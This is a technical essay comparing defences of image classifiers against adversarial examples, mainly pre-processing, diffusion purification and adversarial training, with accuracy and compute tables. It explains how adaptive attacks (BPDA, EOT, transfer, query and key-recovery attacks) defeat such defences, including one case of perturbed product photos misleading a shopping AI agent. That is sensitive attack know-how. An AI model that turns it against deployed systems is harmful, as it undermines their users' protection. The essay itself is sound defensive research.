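On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with this defence scored 82.9% on clean images, ten points below the undefended network and one point above an adversarially trained one. Xiao and Zheng report at least 78.1% accuracy under all their attacks at a budget of 0.031, compared with 42.7% for adversarial training under PGD. They did not test SVHN.

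There are several reasons to doubt the 78.1%. It is more than four points above the 73.71% record, although the network is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The most successful attack was also a black-box one, which copied adversarial images from an independently trained network, while the white-box BPDA attacks left 80.2% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a warning sign. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, which has slightly larger photographs, with 40.2% accuracy under the black-box attack and 47.9% under BPDA.

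BPDA through the whole loop found adversarial examples when the transformation took only one or two steps, but hardly any when it took more than four. Xiao and Zheng explain that errors in the approximate gradient build up with each step. That explains why the attack fails, but the adversarial examples may still exist.

They also don't report any attack that targets the choice of $y_L$. An attacker who changed $f_b$'s least likely class would redirect a perturbation six times larger than their own. We don't know whether that would fool the main classifier, but a convincing evaluation should test it. Until the defense withstands a stronger attack, 78.1% is best read as a loose upper bound.

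### When does the saving run out?

Xiao and Zheng timed the defence on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and a single GPU.

| Method | Training for 80 epochs | Classifying 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Attack on a second network | 82 minutes | 17 seconds |
| Adversarial training | 460 minutes | 4 seconds |

Adversarial training took 8.2 times as long as standard training, close to the estimates above. The defence took only 1.5 times as long because $f_b$ is so small. Counting the multiplications in its layers gives about 45 million per image, roughly a twelfth of the number in the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18. Thirteen attack steps on $f_b$ therefore take about as much computation as two forward passes through the main network.

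The defence saves 378 minutes in training but takes an extra 1.3 milliseconds for every image it classifies. The saving is used up after

$$\frac{378\times 60\ \text{seconds}}{0.0013\ \text{seconds per image}}\approx 17\ \text{million images}.$$

Xiao and Zheng consider the extra time at test negligible compared with training, but that depends on how much the classifier is used. The GPU would take more than nine years to process 17 million images at 5,000 a day, but only about eight hours at full speed.

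Xiao and Zheng do not say whether the 82 minutes include training $f_b$, so the real saving may be slightly smaller. If adversarial training time scales with the number of multiplications, $f_b$ would need about 37 minutes. If the 82 minutes exclude this, the defence would take 119 minutes, and the break-even point would fall to about 16 million images. A developer who reused the same $f_b$ for several classifiers would spend those 37 minutes only once.

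### Cheaper adversarial training

The calculation changes much more if the developer uses a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. Two well-known methods avoid the ten attack steps.

Free adversarial training gets two gradients from one backward pass. It uses one to update the weights and the other to update the perturbation, then repeats this several times on the same images so that the perturbation can build up. If the developer repeats each batch eight times and trains for an eighth as many epochs, the total computation is close to that of standard training. The drawbacks are that each image appears in fewer separate epochs and the perturbation is always one update behind the weights.

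Single-step training uses a random starting point and one FGSM step, so $K=1$. By the simple formula, it takes twice as much computation as standard training. By the earlier unit count, it takes five units instead of three, or about 1.7 times as much.

For the ResNet-18 in Xiao and Zheng's experiment, single-step training would then take between 93 and 112 minutes. Their defence would save at most half an hour, and its slower classification would cancel that saving after 0.5 to 1.4 million images. If the 82 minutes don't include training $f_b$, the defence saves nothing.

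Single-step adversarial training gives less robustness than the ten-step version, but it still beat noise and filtering by 9.5 points in Stalder and colleagues' EOT test. Both methods used the same weak network, so a better network would probably raise both scores.

The main risk of training with FGSM, a single-step attack, is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM. FGSM takes one large step to the edge of the permitted range, so the network can learn to classify that point correctly while still misclassifying points between it and the original image. PGD finds these points because it takes a series of smaller steps. The training loss doesn't reveal the problem because PGD isn't used in training.

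Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, examines how this happens. In one experiment with twice the usual budget, single-step training collapsed in the ninth epoch. Lin traces the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, which are training images that the attack step failed to make misleading. Learning from them bends the decision boundary slightly, which produces more of them and bends the boundary further. Penalising such examples during training can prevent the collapse.

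Lin also finds that collapsed networks rely on shortcuts that defeat the single-step attack without making the network robust. Small, targeted changes to the weights during training disrupt these shortcuts. A third explanation links catastrophic overfitting to ordinary overfitting, because in both the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly.

A simpler precaution is to run a short PGD attack from time to time and stop training if accuracy drops. Stalder and colleagues used early stopping for their fast network, and their training settings included a five-step PGD attack. An occasional check takes little computation compared with running ten attack steps on every batch.

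Single-step methods may suit SVHN less well than CIFAR-10, because attacks on SVHN seem to need more steps and a single step probably gives a worse estimate of the most harmful change. A single-step recipe that works on CIFAR-10 may therefore not work on SVHN.

### Costs that move elsewhere

Simple filters add almost no computation at test time. Stalder and colleagues estimate that a bilateral filter with a window $k$ pixels wide takes about $33k^2HW$ operations, where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image. On a CIFAR-10 image, ten passes take 3.58 million FLOPs and 50 passes about 16 million, less than 1% of what WideResNet-28-4 needs. Adding noise takes only 68,000. The share is larger for a compact classifier, but rounding, JPEG compression and filtering all take little computation. Their drawback is low robust accuracy.

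Retraining on transformed images can require more computation. ME-Net uses ten copies of each of the 50,000 training images, and rebuilding them with the nuclear norm takes about a second per copy, or nearly six days on one CPU. Each test image then takes another second. PixelDefend avoids retraining but runs 100 optimisation steps on each input. Xiao and Zheng found its transformation about ten times slower than theirs, even when both used the same network architecture.

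Ensemble Everything Everywhere stacks four resolutions of the image into one input, so it needs one pass through the main network, plus small classifiers for the intermediate layers. The ensemble of three networks triples this computation.

Diffusion purification requires a second large network. Li and colleagues' purifier has 104 million parameters, in addition to the 267 million in their CIFAR-10 classifier. They could download a trained diffusion model for CIFAR-10 but had to train their own for SVHN. How much training computation the method saves therefore depends partly on whether someone has already published a suitable diffusion model.

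Fine-tuning ADBM, the purifier trained on adversarial images, takes 30,000 updates, about a tenth as many as training the original diffusion model. Each update includes three attack steps through both the purifier and the classifier, and takes nine of the units used above in purifier computation instead of three. The fine-tuning therefore takes about 30% as much computation as the original training, plus the passes through the classifier.

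Adversarial training on synthetic images also involves hidden computation, because a model has to generate the images first. Bartoldson and colleagues' generators took between 5 and 20 steps per image. At 20 steps each, 300 million images require at least six billion passes through a diffusion network. For CIFAR-10, developers can instead download ready-made images, as Stalder and colleagues did, just as they can download a purifier.

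The larger difference appears at test time. Li and colleagues measured the combined time for purification and classification, processing one image at a time on one GPU.

| Reverse steps | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 seconds | 0.052 seconds |
| 2 | 0.099 seconds | 0.095 seconds |
| 5 | 0.248 seconds | 0.229 seconds |
| 100 (original DiffPure) | 4.420 seconds | 4.349 seconds |

Each reverse step adds about 0.044 seconds, which leaves roughly 0.016 seconds for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The original DiffPure is therefore more than 250 times slower than the classifier alone, and would take over 12 hours to process the 10,000 test images one by one. A majority vote over 128 purifications, as in Kassis and colleagues' tests, would take more than nine minutes per image.

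Most of this time is unnecessary, because DiffPure with the deterministic sampler is about as robust with one reverse step as with 100. ADBM loses only two points with one step instead of five. With one step, classification takes about four times as long as without a purifier, which many applications could tolerate.

Even so, purification fairly soon uses up the computation saved by skipping modest adversarial training. The 28 GPU-hours for the robust WideResNet-28-4 equal the extra time that 100-step DiffPure spends on about 23,000 images, or on about 2.3 million images with one reverse step. The times were measured on the same model of GPU, but processing images in large batches would make purification faster and raise both image counts.

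Testing a purifier also takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues' attack on the original DiffPure would take about 2,500 GPU-hours for their 512 test images at 0.044 seconds per call to the denoising network, not counting the backward passes. If batching made each call ten times faster, the test would still take about nine times as long as training the small robust classifier. With five reverse steps, the attack takes about as much computation as AutoAttack.

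### Training, inference and robustness together

The table uses the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 or the nearest tested value. It gives training and inference computation as multiples of what the same classifier needs without a defence, unless another unit is shown. The training figures for purifiers leave out the classifier, which needs only ordinary training. A dash means no figure from a comparable attack is known.

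| Defence | Training cost | Inference cost | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| JPEG compression | About 1 | About 1 | 0.8% | – |
| Thermometer encoding | About 1 | About 1 | 0% | – |
| Noise, then 50 filter passes | About 1 | About 1 | 30.8% | – |
| ME-Net, nuclear norm | About 1, plus six CPU-days | 1, plus a CPU-second | 13% | – |
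| Ensemble Everything Everywhere, one network | About 1 | About 1 | 10.9% | – |
| Attack on a second network (Xiao and Zheng) | 1.5 to 2.1 | 4.3 | 78.1%, original attacks only | – |
| DiffPure, 100 reverse steps | One diffusion model | 4.4 seconds | 45.83% | – |
| DiffPure, five reverse steps | One diffusion model | 0.25 seconds | 42.2% | 39.7% |
| ADBM, five reverse steps | About 1.3 diffusion models | 0.25 seconds | 47.7% | 47.9% |
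| Single-step adversarial training | 1.7 to 2 | 1 | 40.3% | – |
| Ten-step adversarial training, 1 million synthetic images | 9 per update, 28 GPU-hours in all | 1 | 58.28% | – |
| Ten-step adversarial training, 50 million synthetic images | 9 per update | 1 | 70.72% | 64.00% |
| Ten-step adversarial training, 300 million synthetic images | 9 per update, over $10^{21}$ FLOPs in all | 1 | 73.71% | – |

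## When does a pre-processing step still help?

Pre-processing has not matched good adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or SVHN under a competent white-box attack. It may still help if the attacker lacks white-box access, or if the developer also adversarially trains the classifier.

### Attacks built on another network

Many attackers cannot get the classifier's weights, so they use a transfer attack, in which they make adversarial images against a substitute network and then feed them to the classifier. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed the front end in *MAPE* mainly to defend against this attack. It is a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another of the same size. It estimates the adversarial change and subtracts it from the input.

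Training repeats the following steps.

1. Pick one of ten types of ready-trained classifier, favouring one that behaves differently from the last and has had little use so far.
2. Attack that classifier for 20 steps, with a random budget between 4/255 and 12/255.
3. Pass the attacked images, mixed with clean ones, through the front end and then the classifier.
4. Adjust the front end to reduce the classification error, and leave the classifier alone.

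The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The attacker used ShuffleNet, a small network not used in training the defences, to attack a ResNet-34. BIM is PGD without the random start, and VNIM is a version designed to transfer better between networks. HGD is an older denoising network.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | BIM | VNIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.82% | 51.24% | 9.90% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training | 88.48% | 85.42% | 86.17% | 84.86% |
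| Mixup Inference | 95.30% | 88.84% | 93.72% | 91.81% |
| HGD | 93.49% | 91.86% | 92.07% | 93.22% |
| MAPE | 95.37% | 95.28% | 94.76% | 95.18% |

MAPE loses less than half a point of accuracy on clean images and almost none under attack. Using many classifiers in training helps. A front end trained only on attacks against ResNet-34 scored about 92% on the ShuffleNet images. The finished front end also protected a vision transformer that was not used in its training, keeping the transformer's accuracy above 96%.

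MAPE's lead over adversarial training would probably shrink if the comparison used a more accurate adversarially trained network. The one used here scores only 88.48% on clean images, while the one from Huang and colleagues scores 95.13%. If a transfer attack lowered that network's accuracy by three or four points, as it did with the network used here, MAPE would lead by about the same amount.

MAPE doesn't clearly save training computation either, since it takes 20 attack steps per batch instead of the usual 10. However, it attacks fixed classifiers, so a developer could generate the adversarial images once and reuse them. One front end can also serve several classifiers.

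Some of the scores are suspiciously high. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, HGD scored 69.08% on clean images but 72.85% on images from one of the FGSM attacks. Label leakage is one possible explanation. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation may contain information about that label, which a front end trained on such images can learn to use.

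### What happens as the attacker learns more

Liu and colleagues tested better-informed attackers only on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class set of photographs, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. On clean images, MAPE scored 74.86% and adversarial training scored 58.39%.

| What the attacker used | MAPE, BIM | MAPE, VNIM | Adversarial training, BIM | Adversarial training, VNIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated network | 70.28% | 69.92% | 56.28% | 55.59% |
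| Their own copy of the defended system | 54.42% | 51.29% | 29.22% | 29.04% |
| The defended system itself | 0.11% | 2.34% | 15.42% | 16.33% |

In the middle row, the attacker knew the design of the classifier and the front end and had the training data, but had to train their own version from a different random start. MAPE lost 16 to 19 points from the row above but still did much better than adversarial training. An attacker with the real weights beat MAPE almost every time.

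Nobody appears to have tested MAPE on CIFAR-10 against the last two attacks. Its 95% figure applies only to an attacker who uses an unrelated network and ignores the front end, so it is not comparable with the 73.71% record.

A high transfer score is weak evidence of white-box robustness. Mixup Inference, for example, scored about 92% in the CIFAR-10 transfer test, but Tramèr and colleagues had already found that it barely improved on the undefended network under an adaptive attack.

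### Attackers who can send queries

Liu and colleagues exclude query attacks because these attacks require many requests and are easier to detect. That is reasonable for a service that limits each user to a few requests, but less so for one that allows thousands.

Square, the query-based attack in AutoAttack, almost completely broke Boytsov and colleagues' deterministic front end. MAPE is also a deterministic network in front of a fixed classifier, so it needs to be tested against Square too.

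Randomised defences did much better against the Square attack. On SVHN, the diffusion purifier ADBM beat the best adversarially trained network in the comparison by 26 points. Against this attack, pre-processing seems to offer a benefit that adversarial training does not, at least until the attacker repeats each query and averages the outputs.

### What secrecy buys

A developer might hide the filter and hope the attacker doesn't learn about it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection would remain if the attacker did, although their task is very different from classifying CIFAR-10 images. In their task, an AI agent looks at a web shop page and chooses one of five products. The attacker tries to make the agent choose a wrong product by altering that product's photo by up to 64/255, which is eight times the usual limit and visible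 to people.

The unaware attacker in the table knew the agent's model but not the defence. The informed attacker started from the unaware attacker's perturbation and ran 60 more steps through the defence. It used BPDA for JPEG and averaged two draws for the random defences. Each figure covers 60 pages.

| Defence | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
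| Gaussian noise, 16 pixel levels | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier, one noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion purifier based on *Divide and Conquer* | 87.5% | 57.5% |

Accuracy with JPEG fell from 40% to 8.3% once the attacker adapted. The test used only 60 pages, so the 95% interval for the 8.3% is 1.7% to 16.7%, but even the top of that range is far below 40%. The purifiers kept more of their accuracy, but the attack used only two draws per step, which is weak against a random defence, and Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' figures as upper bounds.

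An attacker who knows only that some kind of compression is likely, and not the actual setting, can also reduce accuracy. In a second task, the agent answered questions about text in photographs, with perturbations of at most 8/255. With JPEG compression at quality 20, accuracy was 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for qualities between 60 and 95. It fell to 57.1% when the attacker added one perturbation prepared for qualities from 10 to 95.

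### Secret keys

A secret key makes the transformation much harder to guess. Suppose the defender divides each image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, shuffles the 48 colour values in every block into the same secret order, which is the key, and trains an ordinary classifier on the shuffled images. There are $48!$ possible orders, or about $10^{61}$, so an attacker can't try them all. An attacker who trains a substitute on ordinary images gets gradients from a different system, so their perturbations may transfer badly.

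All of this protection comes from the key. Shuffling multiplies the image by a permutation matrix $P$, so

$$\|P\delta\|_\infty=\|\delta\|_\infty,\qquad \nabla_x L\big(f(Px),y\big)=P^{\top}\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=Px}.$$

The perturbation reaches the classifier at its full size, and the gradient is exact. An attacker with the key can therefore run ordinary PGD on an otherwise standard network, without BPDA or EOT.

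The defender can lose the secret in several ways. Someone may leak the key, and replacing it means retraining the classifier, which was trained on images in that order. If the weights leak without the key, the attacker can search for the key by trying an order, checking whether the classifier recognises ordinary photographs, and keeping the swaps that help. Every block uses the same order, so a single image provides 64 examples of it.

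An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores may not need the key. The Square attack can search on unshuffled images because the defender shuffles them before classification. The attacker can also train a substitute model on the scores, as Hashemi and colleagues showed with thermometer encoding. The keyed layer that Rakin and colleagues proposed in *Blind Pre-Processing* is open to the same approach.

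Secrecy works best when the system returns only a class label, limits queries, and runs on hardware the attacker cannot inspect. It does not reduce the number of adversarial examples, so the defender also needs to know what would happen if the secret got out.

### Averaging over flips and crops

A developer who has already trained a network adversarially may want a small improvement for little extra computation. A pre-processing step is worth adding in this case only if the network classifies attacked images more accurately with the step than without it, when the attack targets the whole system, including the step.

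Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, tried the simplest version. They made several fixed copies of each image $x$, such as a mirror image and slightly shifted crops, and averaged the classifier's scores:

$$F(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(T_i x).$$

Each $T_i$ only moves or drops pixels, and nothing is random, so the attacker can compute the exact gradient. The team chose these transformations for that reason.

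Adding the pre-processing step to seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, without retraining them, raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by 1.26 to 2.74 points, with an average of 2.04. The strongest network went from 63.29% to 64.55%. Clean accuracy never changed by more than 0.3 points.

These gains are more believable than most because the pre-processing did not obstruct the attack. Square remained weaker than the gradient attacks, as expected. The averages may be slightly too high, though, because Pérez and colleagues report results from the best set of transformations for each network.

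The best result for one network used eight copies of each image, which took eight times the usual computation at test time. Adding only the mirror image doubled the computation and gave 1.70 points of the 2.38-point gain.

The pre-processing step can help an undefended network, but it does not replace adversarial training. On an ordinary ResNet-18, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.18% to 29.81%, though only at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Pérez and colleagues used this smaller budget because an undefended network keeps almost no accuracy at the usual one.

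### Noise and filtering with adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues claim a larger benefit for their combination of Gaussian noise and repeated bilateral filtering. With this step alone, accuracy under EOT was at most 30.8%, but they also put the step in front of WideResNets and adversarially trained the whole system. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the number of filter passes in training and at test time. Networks without the step are deterministic, so testing them does not require the EOT version of AutoAttack.

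| Network | Synthetic images | Filter passes | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 1 million | None | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 1 million | 10 / 50 | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | None | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 20 / 80 | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 150 million | None | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
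| WideResNet-82-12 | 50 million | 20 / 100 | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 500 million | None | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

The system and the best earlier model in the comparison are roughly tied on robustness. The headline claim is that the system's 74.32% beats the earlier model's 73.71%, but the system adds noise to every image, so its EOT figure of 73.00% is the relevant one. That is 0.71 points below the earlier model, and the sampling error would be about 0.9 points even with all 10,000 test images. The system's clean accuracy is also 3.56 points lower.

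The pre-processing step looks more useful when compared with the same network without it. It raised accuracy under EOT by 4.1 points for the smallest network and 6.5 points for WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million images, with little change in clean accuracy. The gain for WideResNet-82-12 was only 1.6 points. Stalder and colleagues suggest that large networks may be close to the limit of human performance, or may learn a similar transformation.

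These gains may not be real robustness. Switching to EOT lowered the smallest network's score by about five points, which shows that noise was obstructing the standard attack. More draws might lower the score further. The released EOT version of AutoAttack also leaves out Square, a query attack, so it would miss masking that only this kind of attack reveals.

To check for masking, Stalder and colleagues designed an attack called TABPDA, which removes the noise and applies only the filter. They reasoned that the noise averages to zero, so the filtered image is the average output. On the two WideResNet-28 designs, the pre-processing step still improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the usual budget under every attack they tried, including TABPDA.

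That check has problems. The bilateral filter is non-linear, so the average of the filtered noisy images differs from the filtered clean image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 makes neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.25. At that difference, the first filter pass gives a neighbour less than 5% of the weight it would give one of equal value, so it smooths a noisy image much less than a clean one.

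TABPDA also seems to be a weak attack. On a ten-class set of larger photographs, it reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 16.1%, while a ten-step version of PGD reduced it to 10.9%. That network has no pre-processing to bypass, so the difference comes from TABPDA's poorer search for adversarial inputs. TABPDA takes at most ten steps, and there are no published results for it on the network that scored 74.32%.

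Stalder and colleagues suspect that masking explains the especially large gains under $\ell_2$ attacks and bigger budgets, because those gains mostly disappeared under TABPDA. They say masking also hinders the PGD attack used in training. The same problem appears to have weakened ME-Net and thermometer encoding, so training with a better attack might make the network more robust.

### Does it take 35% of the computation?

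Stalder and colleagues also say that their best network used about 35% of the training FLOPs of the leading model. At 27 forward passes' worth of computation per training image, WideResNet-82-12 needs

$$51.81\times10^{9}\times 27\times 3{,}000\times 50{,}000\approx 2.1\times10^{20}.$$

Judging by its depth and width, WideResNet-94-16 needs about twice as much computation per image. It also processed 3.3 times as many images, which brings its total computation to roughly $1.4\times10^{21}$. The ratio is then 15%, so the saving is larger than claimed.

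The 35% may come from a formula error. The paper fits straight lines to accuracy against the base-10 logarithm of training FLOPs, but converts back with powers of $e$ instead of 10. At 73% accuracy, this gives a ratio of 35%, while the correct conversion gives 9%.

Much of the difference in both figures comes from training a smaller network for fewer epochs, not from the pre-processing step. Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-82-12 also trained for 3,000 epochs, so it took about the same computation, and it reached 71.41% without the step. By this comparison, the step adds 1.59 points. On the line fitted to earlier work, gaining those points by training alone takes about 2.4 times as much computation ($10^{1.59/4.21}$).

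By that estimate, the step lets a developer reach the same robustness with about 42% of the training computation. This is close to the original claim, but it assumes that the 73.00% figure holds under stronger attacks and that the developer accepts clean accuracy 2.9 points lower. Stalder and colleagues attribute most of that loss to using a third as many synthetic images and to slight differences in training.

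### When the step makes things worse

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found the opposite effect. They placed three denoising networks (APE-G, HGD and NRP) in front of adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifiers and attacked each whole system at 8/255. The table's columns are for classifiers trained with TRADES, ordinary adversarial training and MART, where TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. JATP is the team's remedy.

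| Front end | TRADES, AutoAttack | Ordinary, PGD | MART, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.10% | 43.29% | 48.54% |
| APE-G | 16.35% | 27.35% | 34.34% |
| HGD | 17.36% | 7.86% | 10.97% |
| NRP | 18.51% | 13.71% | 21.32% |
| JATP | 43.25% | 41.65% | 46.75% |
| JATP, trained together with a classifier | – | 43.89% | 48.29% |

Each of the older front ends removed much of the robustness that adversarial training had provided. HGD scored above 90% in the transfer test on CIFAR-10, so a developer who relied on such tests could install HGD and make the system much easier to attack.

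A denoising front end can weaken an adversarially trained classifier, mainly because the denoising network can be attacked too. Adversarial training prepares the classifier for changes of up to 8/255 at its own input. If the front end amplifies a change, the classifier receives a larger one than it was trained to resist. Zhou and colleagues found that the average $\ell_1$ distance between attacked and clean images rose from 7.51 before the front end to 18.68 after it. Some of this increase may be distortion that the front end adds to any image.

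The usual training method does not prepare a front end for attacks aimed at its own weaknesses, because the developer attacks only the fixed classifier and trains the front end to clean up the results. When Zhou and colleagues retrained APE-G and HGD on attacks against the whole system, robustness improved but was still lower than with no front end. They concluded that the training loss also had to penalise the front end's vulnerability.

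JATP, which stands for joint adversarial training based pre-processing, does both. In each round, it attacks the combination $f(g(x))$ by searching for the change that most disturbs the classifier's internal features. It avoids using the label in this search to prevent label leakage. It then updates only the front end, to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{class}}+5\,(1-p_y)\,\ell_{\text{feature}}+3\,\|g(x+\delta)-x\|_2 .$$

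The first term penalises wrong classifications. The second penalises differences between the internal features of the clean and attacked images, and has more weight when $p_y$, the probability given to the correct class on the clean image, is low. The third keeps the cleaned image close to the original, which helps the front end work with other classifiers.

JATP adversarially trains the front end, in addition to the classifier's own adversarial training. This repairs nearly all the damage but adds little. Under AutoAttack, JATP is 0.85 points below the bare TRADES network. When the front end is trained with one classifier and then moved to others, accuracy under PGD is within a point of having no front end. JATP's only consistent gain is in clean accuracy, which rose by 0.3 to 1.3 points on the three classifiers it was transferred to.

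The noise and bilateral filter may avoid this problem because the filter has no learned weights for an attacker to exploit and the classifier trains with the step in place. Averaging over flips and crops is safer still, because flipping or cropping an image doesn't enlarge the attacker's change to any pixel.

Some defences run an optimisation for every test image, adjusting either the image or the network before making a prediction. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated a range of these. None significantly improved on the best fixed networks, and some made the underlying network less robust while taking more computation for every image.
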